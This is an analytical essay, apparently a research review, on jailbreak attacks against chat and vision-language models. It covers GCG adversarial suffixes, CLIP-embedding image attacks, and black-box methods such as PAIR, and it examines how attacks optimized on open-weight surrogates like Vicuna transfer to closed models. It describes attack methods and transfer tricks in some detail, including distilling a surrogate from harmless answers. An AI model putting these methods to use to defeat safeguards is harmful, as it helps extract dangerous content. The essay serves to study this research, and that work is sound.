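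The attack was much less effective when the attacker had only a different model's weights. Pictures that Qi and colleagues optimized on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on Vicuna, raised the figure for the Llama 2 version to only 17.9% and 20.6%, respectively. These numbers measure toxic wording rather than compliance with harmful requests, so they aren't comparable with the table above.

The attacks by Carlini's and Qi's groups needed the weights of the whole system. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) found that the image encoder's weights could be enough. Developers of vision-language models often used a public version of CLIP as the encoder and left its weights unchanged. An attacker with a copy of that version can therefore calculate the encoder's output for any picture without access to the language model that receives it.

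Their attack splits a harmful request between a picture and a sentence. They chose a target picture of a prohibited subject, then adjusted a harmless-looking picture until CLIP gave it almost the same embedding. The adjusted picture still looked harmless to a person, but the language model received nearly the same input as it would have from the target picture. The sentence was a vague question about the picture's contents, with nothing that would normally cause a refusal. The researchers had not optimized the picture for a particular question, so they could reuse it with others. Making each picture took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest GPU from Google Colab.

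Three volunteers judged the replies without seeing the inputs. The attack worked best when its target pictures combined images of a subject with written words, succeeding 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When Shayegani and colleagues instead matched the picture to CLIP's embedding of a written description, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. CLIP places pictures and text in separate regions of its embedding space, and the researchers suspected that the language model could no longer interpret a picture pushed toward the text region. They also cautioned that LLaMA-Adapter V2 might have had a lower rate because it was worse at interpreting pictures, not because it was safer.

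This was still a gradient attack, but it targeted a component that many systems shared. It was black-box with respect to the language model, so in principle it could work on a closed product that used a public encoder, if the attacker knew which one. However, the success rates come from open models. They are also little evidence of whether an adversarial text string could do the same, because the attack supplied the harmful subject through a picture, whereas the models had learned to refuse it in text.

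### GCG and the harder target

Carlini and colleagues conjectured at the end of their paper that a better search method would be able to make text-only chat models produce harmful output. Their reasons were that attacks using pictures had shown that some embeddings could make these language models misbehave, and that the GPT-2 tests had shown that existing text attacks missed solutions that were there.

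Neither reason was conclusive. Images can produce a vast number of embeddings that text cannot, so typed text might not have been able to produce any of the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues later remarked that attacking a model is fairly easy if the attacker can give it arbitrary embeddings, but public chat services generally accept only text. The question was whether harmful inputs also existed among the much smaller set of embeddings that correspond to real tokens, and whether anyone could find them.

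GCG, a gradient attack that worked on Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat, adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The theory is that a model that has started to agree will usually go on to answer. Like AutoPrompt, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model to test a selection of them. AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position chosen in advance, whereas GCG tests replacements from every position in the suffix and makes the single swap that helps most. GCG can also combine the gradients from many requests to search for one suffix for all of them, and some of these shared suffixes also worked on closed models.

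Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, which adjusts embeddings and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens. They used three tasks from AdvBench, their own benchmark. In the first, the attack had to make the model output an exact harmful string. In the second, it had to find a separate suffix for each harmful request. In the third, they optimized a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

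| Model | Method | Exact string | Separate suffix for each request | Shared suffix on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, so that test could not show which method was stronger. Llama 2-Chat was more resistant, and there GCG succeeded on 84% of new requests while AutoPrompt succeeded on 35%.

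A difference of 49 percentage points on 100 requests is too large to attribute to the choice of requests. But each figure comes from one optimized suffix, and another run of the same method might have found a better or worse one. GCG's lead on Llama 2-Chat also depended a good deal on the task. It was much smaller when each request had its own suffix, with GCG succeeding 56% of the time and AutoPrompt 45%. Surprisingly, GCG did better with a shared suffix, even though tailoring a suffix to each request should make the task easier. One possible explanation is that combining the gradients from 25 requests gives a more reliable guide to which tokens are worth trying.

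The harder task of making the model output an exact string also separated the methods on Vicuna. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on only 25%. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the model had to reproduce every token, which requires much finer control than getting it to comply in its own words. But few attackers would need an exact string. For studying refusals, testing a model that was harder to jailbreak was more informative than setting a harder task for one that was easy to jailbreak.

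The results also show that having the weights was not enough. ARCA and GBDA used Vicuna's gradients in June and mostly failed. GBDA and PEZ used gradients again in July, and neither got above 11% on any task. An attacker also needed a way to turn the gradient into useful token changes and a sensible goal for the search.

The choice of goal may have mattered more than GCG's new search procedure, at least on Vicuna. ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt, scored 6% to 8% on Vicuna in June, while plain AutoPrompt scored 95% and 98% on requests in July. AutoPrompt's algorithm was nearly three years old by then, and Shin and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that it would be easy to adapt to models that write text from left to right. The July tests combined it with the other parts of Zou and colleagues' method, including the aim of making the model start by agreeing. The June attacks had to make a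 model insert a toxic phrase into an otherwise harmless conversation, which is odd behavior for a model. Chat models very often begin replies by agreeing to a request, so the July search had an easier goal.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the June and July experiments counted success differently. It does not show that the success rate on Vicuna rose from 8% to 98% in a month. Carlini and colleagues looked for a chosen toxic phrase anywhere in the reply. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply, which could require a person's judgment. Their exact-string task is closer to the June criterion, but it was stricter about the output, and attackers could write the whole user message rather than only add tokens to someone else's conversation.

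Both groups used GBDA, so its scores provide a rough check. It scored 0% to 1% on Vicuna in June and 0% to 6% in July, so the July tasks were not so easy that any gradient method would succeed. The low scores also suggest that Vicuna refused nearly all AdvBench requests unless the suffix was good. This makes AutoPrompt's and GCG's 98% more convincing than if Vicuna had been as compliant as MiniGPT-4 was in Qi and colleagues' tests.

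Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had done this earlier, since every part of their method already existed in some form. They thought that people who studied attacks on text had been preoccupied with fooling classifiers, such as programs that label a review as positive or negative. Those attacks have to preserve the meaning of the original text, because a wrong label on a review that has become gibberish proves nothing. A jailbreak suffix can be gibberish as long as it makes the chat model give harmful instructions. They also noted that language models had only recently become capable enough for their harmful answers to be worth extracting. Open models that refused were newer still, and Vicuna had been out for less than four months when GCG appeared.

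## Whether the research needed gradients

One argument that open weights made jailbreak research possible starts from timing, since gradient attacks on chat models closely followed the release of open ones. Its premises are that the researchers' methods used gradients, that the makers of closed models did not give outsiders access to them, and that anyone could compute them on Vicuna or Llama 2-Chat.

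The second and third premises are true. The first accurately describes GCG and the image-based attacks, but the conclusion follows only if researchers couldn't have gotten similar results any other way.

### What a gradient saves

Suppose an attacker has a suffix of 20 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000. Changing one token gives 20 × 32,000, or 640,000, new suffixes. An attacker with black-box access has to query the model with each one to learn its effect, but an attacker with the weights can rank them all after a single backward pass, which takes a few times as much computation as running the model once.

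To do this, the attacker represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the current token and zeros for all the others. The backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in all 20 lists. The loss here measures how unlikely the model is to begin with the desired reply. If $g_i[v]$ is the gradient for token $v$ at position $i$, and $x_i$ is the current token there, the predicted effect of swapping in $v$ is

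$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx g_i[v] - g_i[x_i]$$

The most negative values mark the most promising swaps. But these values are linear approximations, like AutoPrompt's scores, so they can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing a whole token. The ranking also treats each swap separately. Two swaps that would each help alone might cancel each other out, so the attacker needs a new gradient after every change.

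Zou and colleagues note that running the model to test the shortlisted token swaps takes by far the most computation in GCG, so even the best-known gradient attack is largely trial and error.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) puts a full GCG attack at about 256,000 runs of the model and 1.8 hours on a data-center GPU. At that rate, testing all 640,000 suffixes to improve a single token would take about four and a half hours. Zou and colleagues found that exhaustive search typically worked well but took too much computation to be practical. Attackers could therefore learn whatever they get from a gradient by running the model enough times. Gradients reduce the number of runs needed, and they are essential only if attackers have no other way to reduce it.

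### Attacks that did without

Image researchers had several ways to make adversarial examples without gradients. The Boundary Attack of 2017 needed only the classifier's final label, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tests two query-based attacks that it describes as highly effective. One of them is a random search in which every query is a new attempt at a better adversarial example. So the field depended less on gradients than the first premise suggests.

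People also jailbroke closed chat models without gradients. Shortly before GCG came out, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) published *Jailbroken*, which describes black-box attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started from a theory of why refusal training fails. Developers train a chat model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Refusal training also covers a much narrower range of text than the model's original training, so the model can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse.

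Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks, and they labeled more than 5,000 replies by hand. They first tested 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. GPT-4 and Claude each complied with every request under at least one of 28 attacks. Allowing 28 tries makes success much easier, but the best single attack still succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Claude. Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude with 0%. On another 317 requests, which the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks, the best single attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

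Some of these attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because the model wasn't capable enough to understand the prompts. Researchers who worked only on small open models might have missed the weaknesses these attacks exploit.

Wei and colleagues still relied mostly on human ingenuity, whereas GCG had automated the search. In October 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, which automated the search without gradients. It uses one language model to write prompts for another and requires only the target's replies. Chao and colleagues later compared PAIR with GCG and with ten popular handwritten jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. PAIR made at most 90 queries per request.

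| Target | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten jailbreaks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | No weights | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | No weights | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | No weights | 17% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | No weights | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | No weights | 0% |

On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded more often than GCG, averaging 34 seconds and about three cents per request. The true success rates may well be higher, because in a test against human labels the judge missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly passed 7% of the failures. PAIR had an advantage because it could try again until the judge passed a reply.

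Results on Llama 2-Chat were better evidence for the value of gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) collected earlier results from tests that used other requests and judges. On the 7-billion-parameter version, GCG succeeded 54% of the time and PAIR 10%. GCG also led on the two larger versions, by 30% to 15% and 38% to 15%. But black-box attacks soon caught up. A method from early 2024 that rephrased requests more persuasively reached 92% on the smallest version with ten tries per request, and 46% with one.

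The attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues first posted in April 2024 needed token probabilities but no gradients. It succeeded on all 50 of their test requests against each size of Llama 2-Chat. It scored 96% against GPT-4 Turbo and, in a later version of the paper, 100% against GPT-4o. The researchers counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it a perfect score, and they also inspected the replies themselves. They tailored the attack to each model and allowed repeated attempts, so these success rates measure what a persistent attacker can achieve.

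They preferred random search to gradients because it was simpler, used less memory and had worked on image classifiers. All three had helped write a random-search attack on such classifiers in 2020. Experience with images could therefore lead researchers to a gradient-free attack on chat models as easily as to GCG. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from several laboratories used gradients as one of four methods, alongside reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming.

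### What the white-box work contributed

Although a gradient-free attack worked in 2024, researchers might not have found it without the white-box attacks of 2023. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit GCG as an inspiration for their search, including its goal of making the model begin its response by agreeing. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes another 2023 attack, which used a genetic algorithm, as a black-box version of GCG.

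However, Zou and colleagues traced GCG's goal to handwritten jailbreaks, Wei and colleagues' black-box study, and the white-box work of Carlini and colleagues, so the goal did not originate with gradient research. GCG's contribution was to show that an automatic search for text could reach that goal on a model with refusal training, which was still a conjecture in June 2023. Once researchers knew that one kind of search had worked, they had more reason to try others.

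Weights can also be useful without gradients. In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) tested two versions of their attack, one using part of the target's weights and the other using only its token probabilities. They scored the replies out of 5 for harmful and informative content. The smallest Llama 2-Chat model averaged 3.50 with the weights and 1.06 without them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 3.44 with them and 3.05 without. Because the difference varied so much between the two models, it is hard to say how much access to the weights helps in general.

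Black-box attackers also depend on what a provider reveals. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, OpenAI's service has supplied token probabilities only since December 2023, so they could not have run their attack on its models when GCG came out. Wang and colleagues note that such services usually return no more than the 20 most likely tokens, too few for one earlier attack that needs 500. Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to use other methods on the Claude models they tested, and they reported a 100% success rate.

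### Other advantages of a local copy

Much of the value of open weights came from having a copy of the model that nobody else could change. Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days to limit the effect of updates. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing and expected that the examples in their paper would probably stop working. A copy of Vicuna downloaded in 2023 still has the same weights, so researchers can repeat an old experiment or try a new attack on it.

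Providers also change their services in ways that can disable an attack without making the model safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe two attacks that relied on an option to adjust the likelihood of particular tokens. Both stopped working when OpenAI changed how the option affected the probabilities returned to users. The researchers also sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with settings that should have made its output repeatable, and the probabilities still varied. Their search worked despite this variation, but less effectively.

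Querying a closed model costs money, and a provider can suspend the account of anyone who appears to be attacking the model or whose work breaks its terms. Some research on closed models has had the companies' support, and Andriushchenko and colleagues thanked OpenAI for credits and Anthropic for free access. A local model has no charge per query, although the researcher still pays for the hardware. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force search on GPT-2, for example, used no gradients but would have been slow and expensive through a paid service.

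Open models were useful to black-box attackers as well. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, an open-weight model, to write PAIR's prompts. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests when Mixtral wrote the prompts and 69% when GPT-3.5 did. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training made it worse at the job and that it was harder to get replies from it in the right format. Their judge, Llama Guard, was also open-weight, and they chose it partly so that others could reproduce their results.

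Closed models could be more accessible to a group without a powerful GPU. In Chao and colleagues' tests, GCG needed 72 gigabytes of GPU memory, while PAIR could run on an ordinary processor and send its queries to online services. *All in How You Ask for It* gives the hardware demands of white-box attacks as one reason for interest in black-box attacks.

### If only laboratory staff had the weights

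Without open chat models, employees of the companies that built closed ones could still have computed gradients, and some of them had the right expertise. Carlini and colleagues' June 2023 paper had 11 authors, seven of whom had positions at Google DeepMind, as did two of the GCG paper's six authors.

Yet both groups published white-box results on models that outsiders could download. Carlini and colleagues said they used open models with image input partly because Google's Gemini was not yet public. They did not say whether the Google employees among them could have tested it internally. Google may have run similar attacks in private, but the paper its employees co-wrote used open models.

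If researchers had published gradient attacks on a secret model, outsiders could not have directly checked the results or tried a better method. Wei and colleagues could similarly confirm their theory only indirectly because GPT-4 and Claude were proprietary, and they called for open replications of safety-trained models. They also left open whether white-box access would lead to stronger jailbreaks, a question that research on GCG began to address later that month.

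The whole field is less likely to have depended on Vicuna or Llama 2-Chat in particular. By July 2023, Zou and colleagues could test their suffixes on several open models that were not based on LLaMA, including Pythia, Falcon and MPT. Someone could have tuned one of these on conversations with ChatGPT, as Vicuna's developers did with LLaMA. The resulting assistant might have been weaker or refused less consistently, and the work might have started later, but the method did not require Meta's models.

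People outside the companies could find jailbreaks, and eventually automate the search, without access to model weights. But they needed open weights to compute exact gradients through a chat model trained to refuse requests, or to study its internal activations. The 2023 releases made this work possible for outsiders that summer, and other researchers could download and attack the same models.

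## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers couldn't compute gradients through ChatGPT or Claude, but they could compute them through Vicuna and hope the resulting jailbreaks would transfer. Kolter described the transfer step as copying the suffixes that worked on open models and pasting them into ChatGPT. Researchers attacking image models could train surrogates to match their targets, but Vicuna's developers had not built it to help attackers, so nobody could be sure in advance that breaking it would reveal anything about the commercial models.

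### GCG on closed models

Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 388 harmful requests they had not used in the optimization. They optimized two suffixes on Vicuna and one on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then made a fourth by joining those three end to end. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
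|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four (ensemble) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

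The ensemble row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked on it. On GPT-3.5 this success rate was 86.6%, higher than that of any single suffix. An attacker would reach it by trying up to four suffixes per request and stopping at the first success.

If the suffixes had succeeded independently of one another on GPT-4, the three with success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% would together have covered about 65% of the requests. The full ensemble of four covered only 46.9%, so the suffixes must often have succeeded on the same requests. Some requests were probably easier than others, and GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of all requests without any attack.

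The combined suffix did much better than the individual suffixes on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that the extra length often left GPT-4 unable to understand the input, so it asked for clarification. These replies count as failed attacks, but they had little to do with GPT-4's refusal training.

The PaLM 2 column isn't comparable with the others. The researchers took one reply from each of the GPT and Claude models, with randomness turned off, but drew eight from PaLM 2 and counted a success if any of them complied. The ensemble therefore had up to 32 chances per request against PaLM 2.

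The paper also gives more than one set of headline success rates. Its running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The discrepancy hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it determines whether the attack worked on more or less than half the requests. The table is the safer source because it shows how the researchers arrived at each figure.

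Even the lowest of these figures for the GPT models was remarkable in July 2023. A suffix optimized on two modest open models had raised GPT-4's compliance from 8.0% to 34.5%, though the researchers had never computed a gradient through GPT-4. The exception was Claude 2, on which the ensemble succeeded for 2.1% of requests, or about eight of 388.

### Why the suffixes transferred

Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies might partly explain why their attacks succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 or Claude 2. Image researchers had found that attacks often transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between two independent models. If so, the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 don't show that these newer models were more robust, because Vicuna may have resembled GPT-3.5 more closely.

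Vicuna's closeness to ChatGPT only partly explains the results. GPT-3.5 had the highest success rate under the ensemble, but with a Vicuna suffix, PaLM 2 complied almost as often, although the eight replies per request make that comparison unfair. Claude Instant complied with 2.6% of requests under the better Vicuna suffix and 37.6% when the researchers added Guanaco to the optimization, a jump that Vicuna's closeness to ChatGPT can't explain. There was only one suffix optimized with Guanaco, though, so luck may have contributed.

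Zou and colleagues think the best test would be to distill other closed models in the same way and see whether attacks on the copies transferred better. They took a step toward this with LLaMA models tuned on Claude's outputs. Suffixes optimized on those models had a higher average success rate across a group of black-box models than suffixes from the other surrogates. But if the distillation explanation is right, the gain should be largest on Claude, and an average over several models can't show whether it was. If the suffixes improved equally on every model, the Claude-tuned models were better surrogates for some other reason.

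By December, Kolter had come to think the most likely cause was pretraining data, since developers train their models on many of the same sources. He dismissed similar architecture as the cause. He accepted that distillation might matter for ChatGPT but pointed out that it couldn't explain success on the other models.

Kolter borrowed the reasoning from research on images. An image classifier can learn patterns that are meaningless to people but help it label new pictures correctly, which researchers call non-robust features. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that exploits one of these patterns can make both mislabel a picture. Language models might likewise have learned that certain odd sequences of words mean something close to "do what I tell you," because this helps them predict text. A suffix that looks random to a person would then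 work as an instruction to several models. Kolter cautioned that "this is all hypothesis right now."

Shared pretraining data could explain why the suffixes worked on models with no connection to ChatGPT. It fits less well with the results for Claude 2, which was nearly immune even though it presumably learned from much of the same internet text. Something else, such as Claude 2's safety training, must also have made a difference. Shared data and training a surrogate on the target's outputs are compatible explanations, since both make the two models process text alike.

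### A test of the similarity explanation

If similarity is what matters, researchers will want to measure it, which requires access to the internals of both models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured it across 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal activations at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others whose activations were closest. Two models are similar, on this measure, if they tend to agree about which instructions are neighbors:

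$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

Here $G_f$ is the set of neighbor pairs in one model and $G_{f'}$ is the set in the other. If 60 of each instruction's 100 neighbors are the same in both models, there are 140 different neighbors per instruction in total, and the score is 60/140, or about 0.43. The researchers used harmless instructions so that the score wouldn't depend on how the models refuse.

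They also applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on every model. They drew ten replies to each prompt, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model was the average of its ten scores there. It counted as a success on the target model if at least one of its ten scores there was 0.5 or higher.

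For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their statistic, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had scored higher on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 would mean that source scores predicted success on the target no better than chance.

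No pair of highly similar models had a low value, while some dissimilar pairs had high ones. Similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. A high value doesn't mean jailbreaks usually transfer, because a source model can be good at ranking which prompts are likeliest to work on the target even if few of them do.

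Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar by distillation, training a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so they mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests. They never sent the teacher a harmful request. In each of the three pairs they tested, the student and teacher came from different families. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The share of neighbors the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%.

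After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This was true of both the fixed collection of prompts and GCG suffixes optimized on the student.

The experiment is strong evidence that distillation can improve transfer. It also makes the 2023 explanation for ChatGPT more believable, since Vicuna's developers had done a similar kind of distillation, though not to help attackers. The results suggest that attacks could transfer from Vicuna even if it hadn't copied ChatGPT's refusals, because harmless answers were enough in this experiment. An attacker could collect such answers on purpose without sending any harmful requests for the company to detect.

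Angell and colleagues' conclusion that shared representations caused the improvement is less clear. Training on another model's answers changes much more than the activations in one layer, and the researchers acknowledge that the rise in transfer during training didn't closely follow the rise in similarity. The teachers were also open models, so their refusals didn't involve the extra filters that companies add to their products.

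### Transfer that failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) had already found, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, that GCG's suffixes transferred between models much less well than the 2023 results implied. They repeated the optimization with the combinations of source models that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, producing three suffixes independently for each combination to check that a result didn't depend on one lucky search. They used Llama Guard to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. They reported how much each suffix changed the attack success rate, so that a model's existing compliance with plain requests didn't inflate the result.

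Meade and colleagues retitled the published version *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). It covers 13 open models and describes transfer among them as "poor and inconsistent." Transfer depended heavily on how a developer had taught a model to refuse. Some developers only fine-tune on example replies. Others also train on human preferences, either with reinforcement learning, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, or with a simpler method called direct preference optimization. Meade and colleagues found that the suffixes did not transfer to models trained on preferences to be harmless. The suffixes transferred more easily to models that were only fine-tuned, which had appeared safe because they refused a range of plain requests.

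This helps explain why the earlier tests on open models had gone so well. Attacks transfer easily to a model that barely refuses. Zou and colleagues reported success rates near 100% on several open models they had not optimized against, but one of them, Pythia, complied almost as often when they only told it to start by agreeing.

Preference training alone can't explain these results, however, because OpenAI had trained its chat models on human preferences and the suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna's unusual relationship to ChatGPT may explain why. Meade and colleagues also found preference-trained models extremely hard to break even with suffixes optimized directly on them, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate on the smallest Llama 2-Chat. The two groups used different judges, and later work showed that GCG's results can vary enormously between runs.

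Image attacks also transferred poorly between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, reported the problem in 2024. Angell and colleagues cite it and work by Meade, Patel and Reddy as evidence that transfer is unreliable, especially to models with heavy safety tuning. Qi and colleagues had already seen weak transfer when they tried attack images from Vicuna-based models on one built on Llama 2-Chat.

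### Attempts to improve transfer

One reason for the failures was already visible in the GCG paper. When Zou and colleagues tracked a suffix through a long optimization run on Vicuna and Guanaco, its success on closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though it was still improving slightly on the open ones. The suffix had apparently become fitted to quirks of the open models that the closed models didn't share.

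In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blamed the goal of the search. GCG aims for one particular opening sentence. If a model would comply but open with different words or formatting, GCG treats that as a failure and keeps searching. The suffix it finds may then depend on how one model phrases its replies. Yang and colleagues changed the goal to allow more variation in the reply, and optimized their attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a successor to Llama 2-Chat.

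The experiments used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Each figure is an average over three runs. The comparison method was a slightly improved version of GCG.

| Target | GCG | Yang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 21.0% |
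| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average | 18.4% | 50.3% |

The average rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, but most of that gain came from models that were fairly easy to break. The attack still failed against GPT-4 on more than six requests out of seven. With Llama 2-Chat as the surrogate instead, the averages were almost the same, at 20.5% and 49.9%, and GPT-4 complied with 16.7% of requests.

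The new attack also raised the success rate on the surrogate itself, from GCG's 31.5% to 85.2%. Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transfer better than weak ones, so part of the improvement in transfer may come from having a more reliable attack. GCG's 31.5% had a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points over the three runs, so a single run could have made the attack look useless or quite effective. The 2023 transfer results should therefore be treated with caution, since each came from one suffix or the better of two.

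Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, loosened the goal further, accepting any reply with the harmful meaning. They also kept the attack text close to ordinary language, on the theory that gibberish is usually tailored to one model. They tested the attack on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and its strongest version used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the surrogate.

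| Target | Plain request | GCG suffixes, transferred | TAP | Lian and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.33% | 31.33% | 43.33% | 46.67% |
| GPT-5 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.67% |

TAP, a black-box attack similar to PAIR, came within a few points of the new attack on GPT-4.1, so using a surrogate gave an attacker little advantage there. The GPT-5 result is more interesting because every earlier method in the comparison failed completely on that model. However, the new attack's 18.67% is the best of four variants of the search. The other three scored 1.67%, 16.00% and 16.67%, and someone attacking GPT-5 for the first time wouldn't have known which to choose.

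Vicuna, a model from 2023, could still serve as a surrogate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Distillation seems an unlikely explanation, because Vicuna learned from conversations with a much earlier ChatGPT. A more general cause, such as similar training text, fits better. Lian and colleagues argue mathematically that coherent attack text should transfer between models, and in their abstract they call transfer guaranteed. Their own results on GPT-5 show that the argument does not guarantee success in practice.

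Researchers can now also use a surrogate from the same company as the target. MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (July 2026) reports that a team found the same weakness in two OpenAI models, the open gpt-oss-20b and the closed GPT-5.

### What success and failure show about the closed model

A successful transfer proves that the closed system has a vulnerability, regardless of why the attack worked on it. The result applies to the complete product, including any filters the company was running, and the attacker needed no access to the weights. Researchers still have to subtract the requests the model would have complied with without the attack. For example, GPT-4.1 complied with 46.67% of requests, but about a third of that compliance would have occurred with plain requests.

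The success rate probably also understates what a persistent attacker could do. The automated ensemble attack on GPT-3.5 failed for about 13% of requests. A member of Zou's team then spent at most 30 seconds rewording each of these, and nearly all of them worked with the suffixes.

A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence about a closed model than a successful one. In Yang and colleagues' results, GCG suffixes from Llama 3 worked on only 17.8% of requests to Vicuna. If Vicuna had been a closed model, an outsider might have taken it for a fairly robust one. But its weights are public, and GCG breaks it almost every time when the attacker uses Vicuna's own gradients.

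The attacker's effort also affects transfer. In Zou and colleagues' tests, suffixes optimized on the smaller Vicuna nearly always worked on the larger versions. When Lian and colleagues gave GCG only a minute per request, it succeeded on 73.65% of requests to the smaller Vicuna, but the suffixes transferred to the 13-billion-parameter version only about 5% of the time. Zou and colleagues' suffixes came from a longer search and had to work on 25 requests at once, which probably made them less specific to one model.

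Claude 2 is the best-known case of failed transfer, but it had weaknesses that GCG's suffixes missed. Zou and colleagues got it to comply by combining a suffix with a word game that replaced key terms in the request. They noticed that Anthropic's chat website seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, but they found no such filter in the API. They controlled the randomness of Claude's replies in their main tests, which suggests that they used the API, so the filter probably doesn't explain the 2.1%. Kolter later reasoned that if people could break Claude with some manual work, a good enough automated search should be able to as well, and that his group's search was not yet good enough.

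A change in filtering can also make an attack fail. Kolter said his group's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT in about October 2023. The model would begin to answer, then stop and decline. He suspected, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation system and then removed it because it interfered with normal use. In his talk that December, one of these attacks worked on ChatGPT on the first attempt. If he was right, the attacks failed and then worked again without any change to the model's own refusals.

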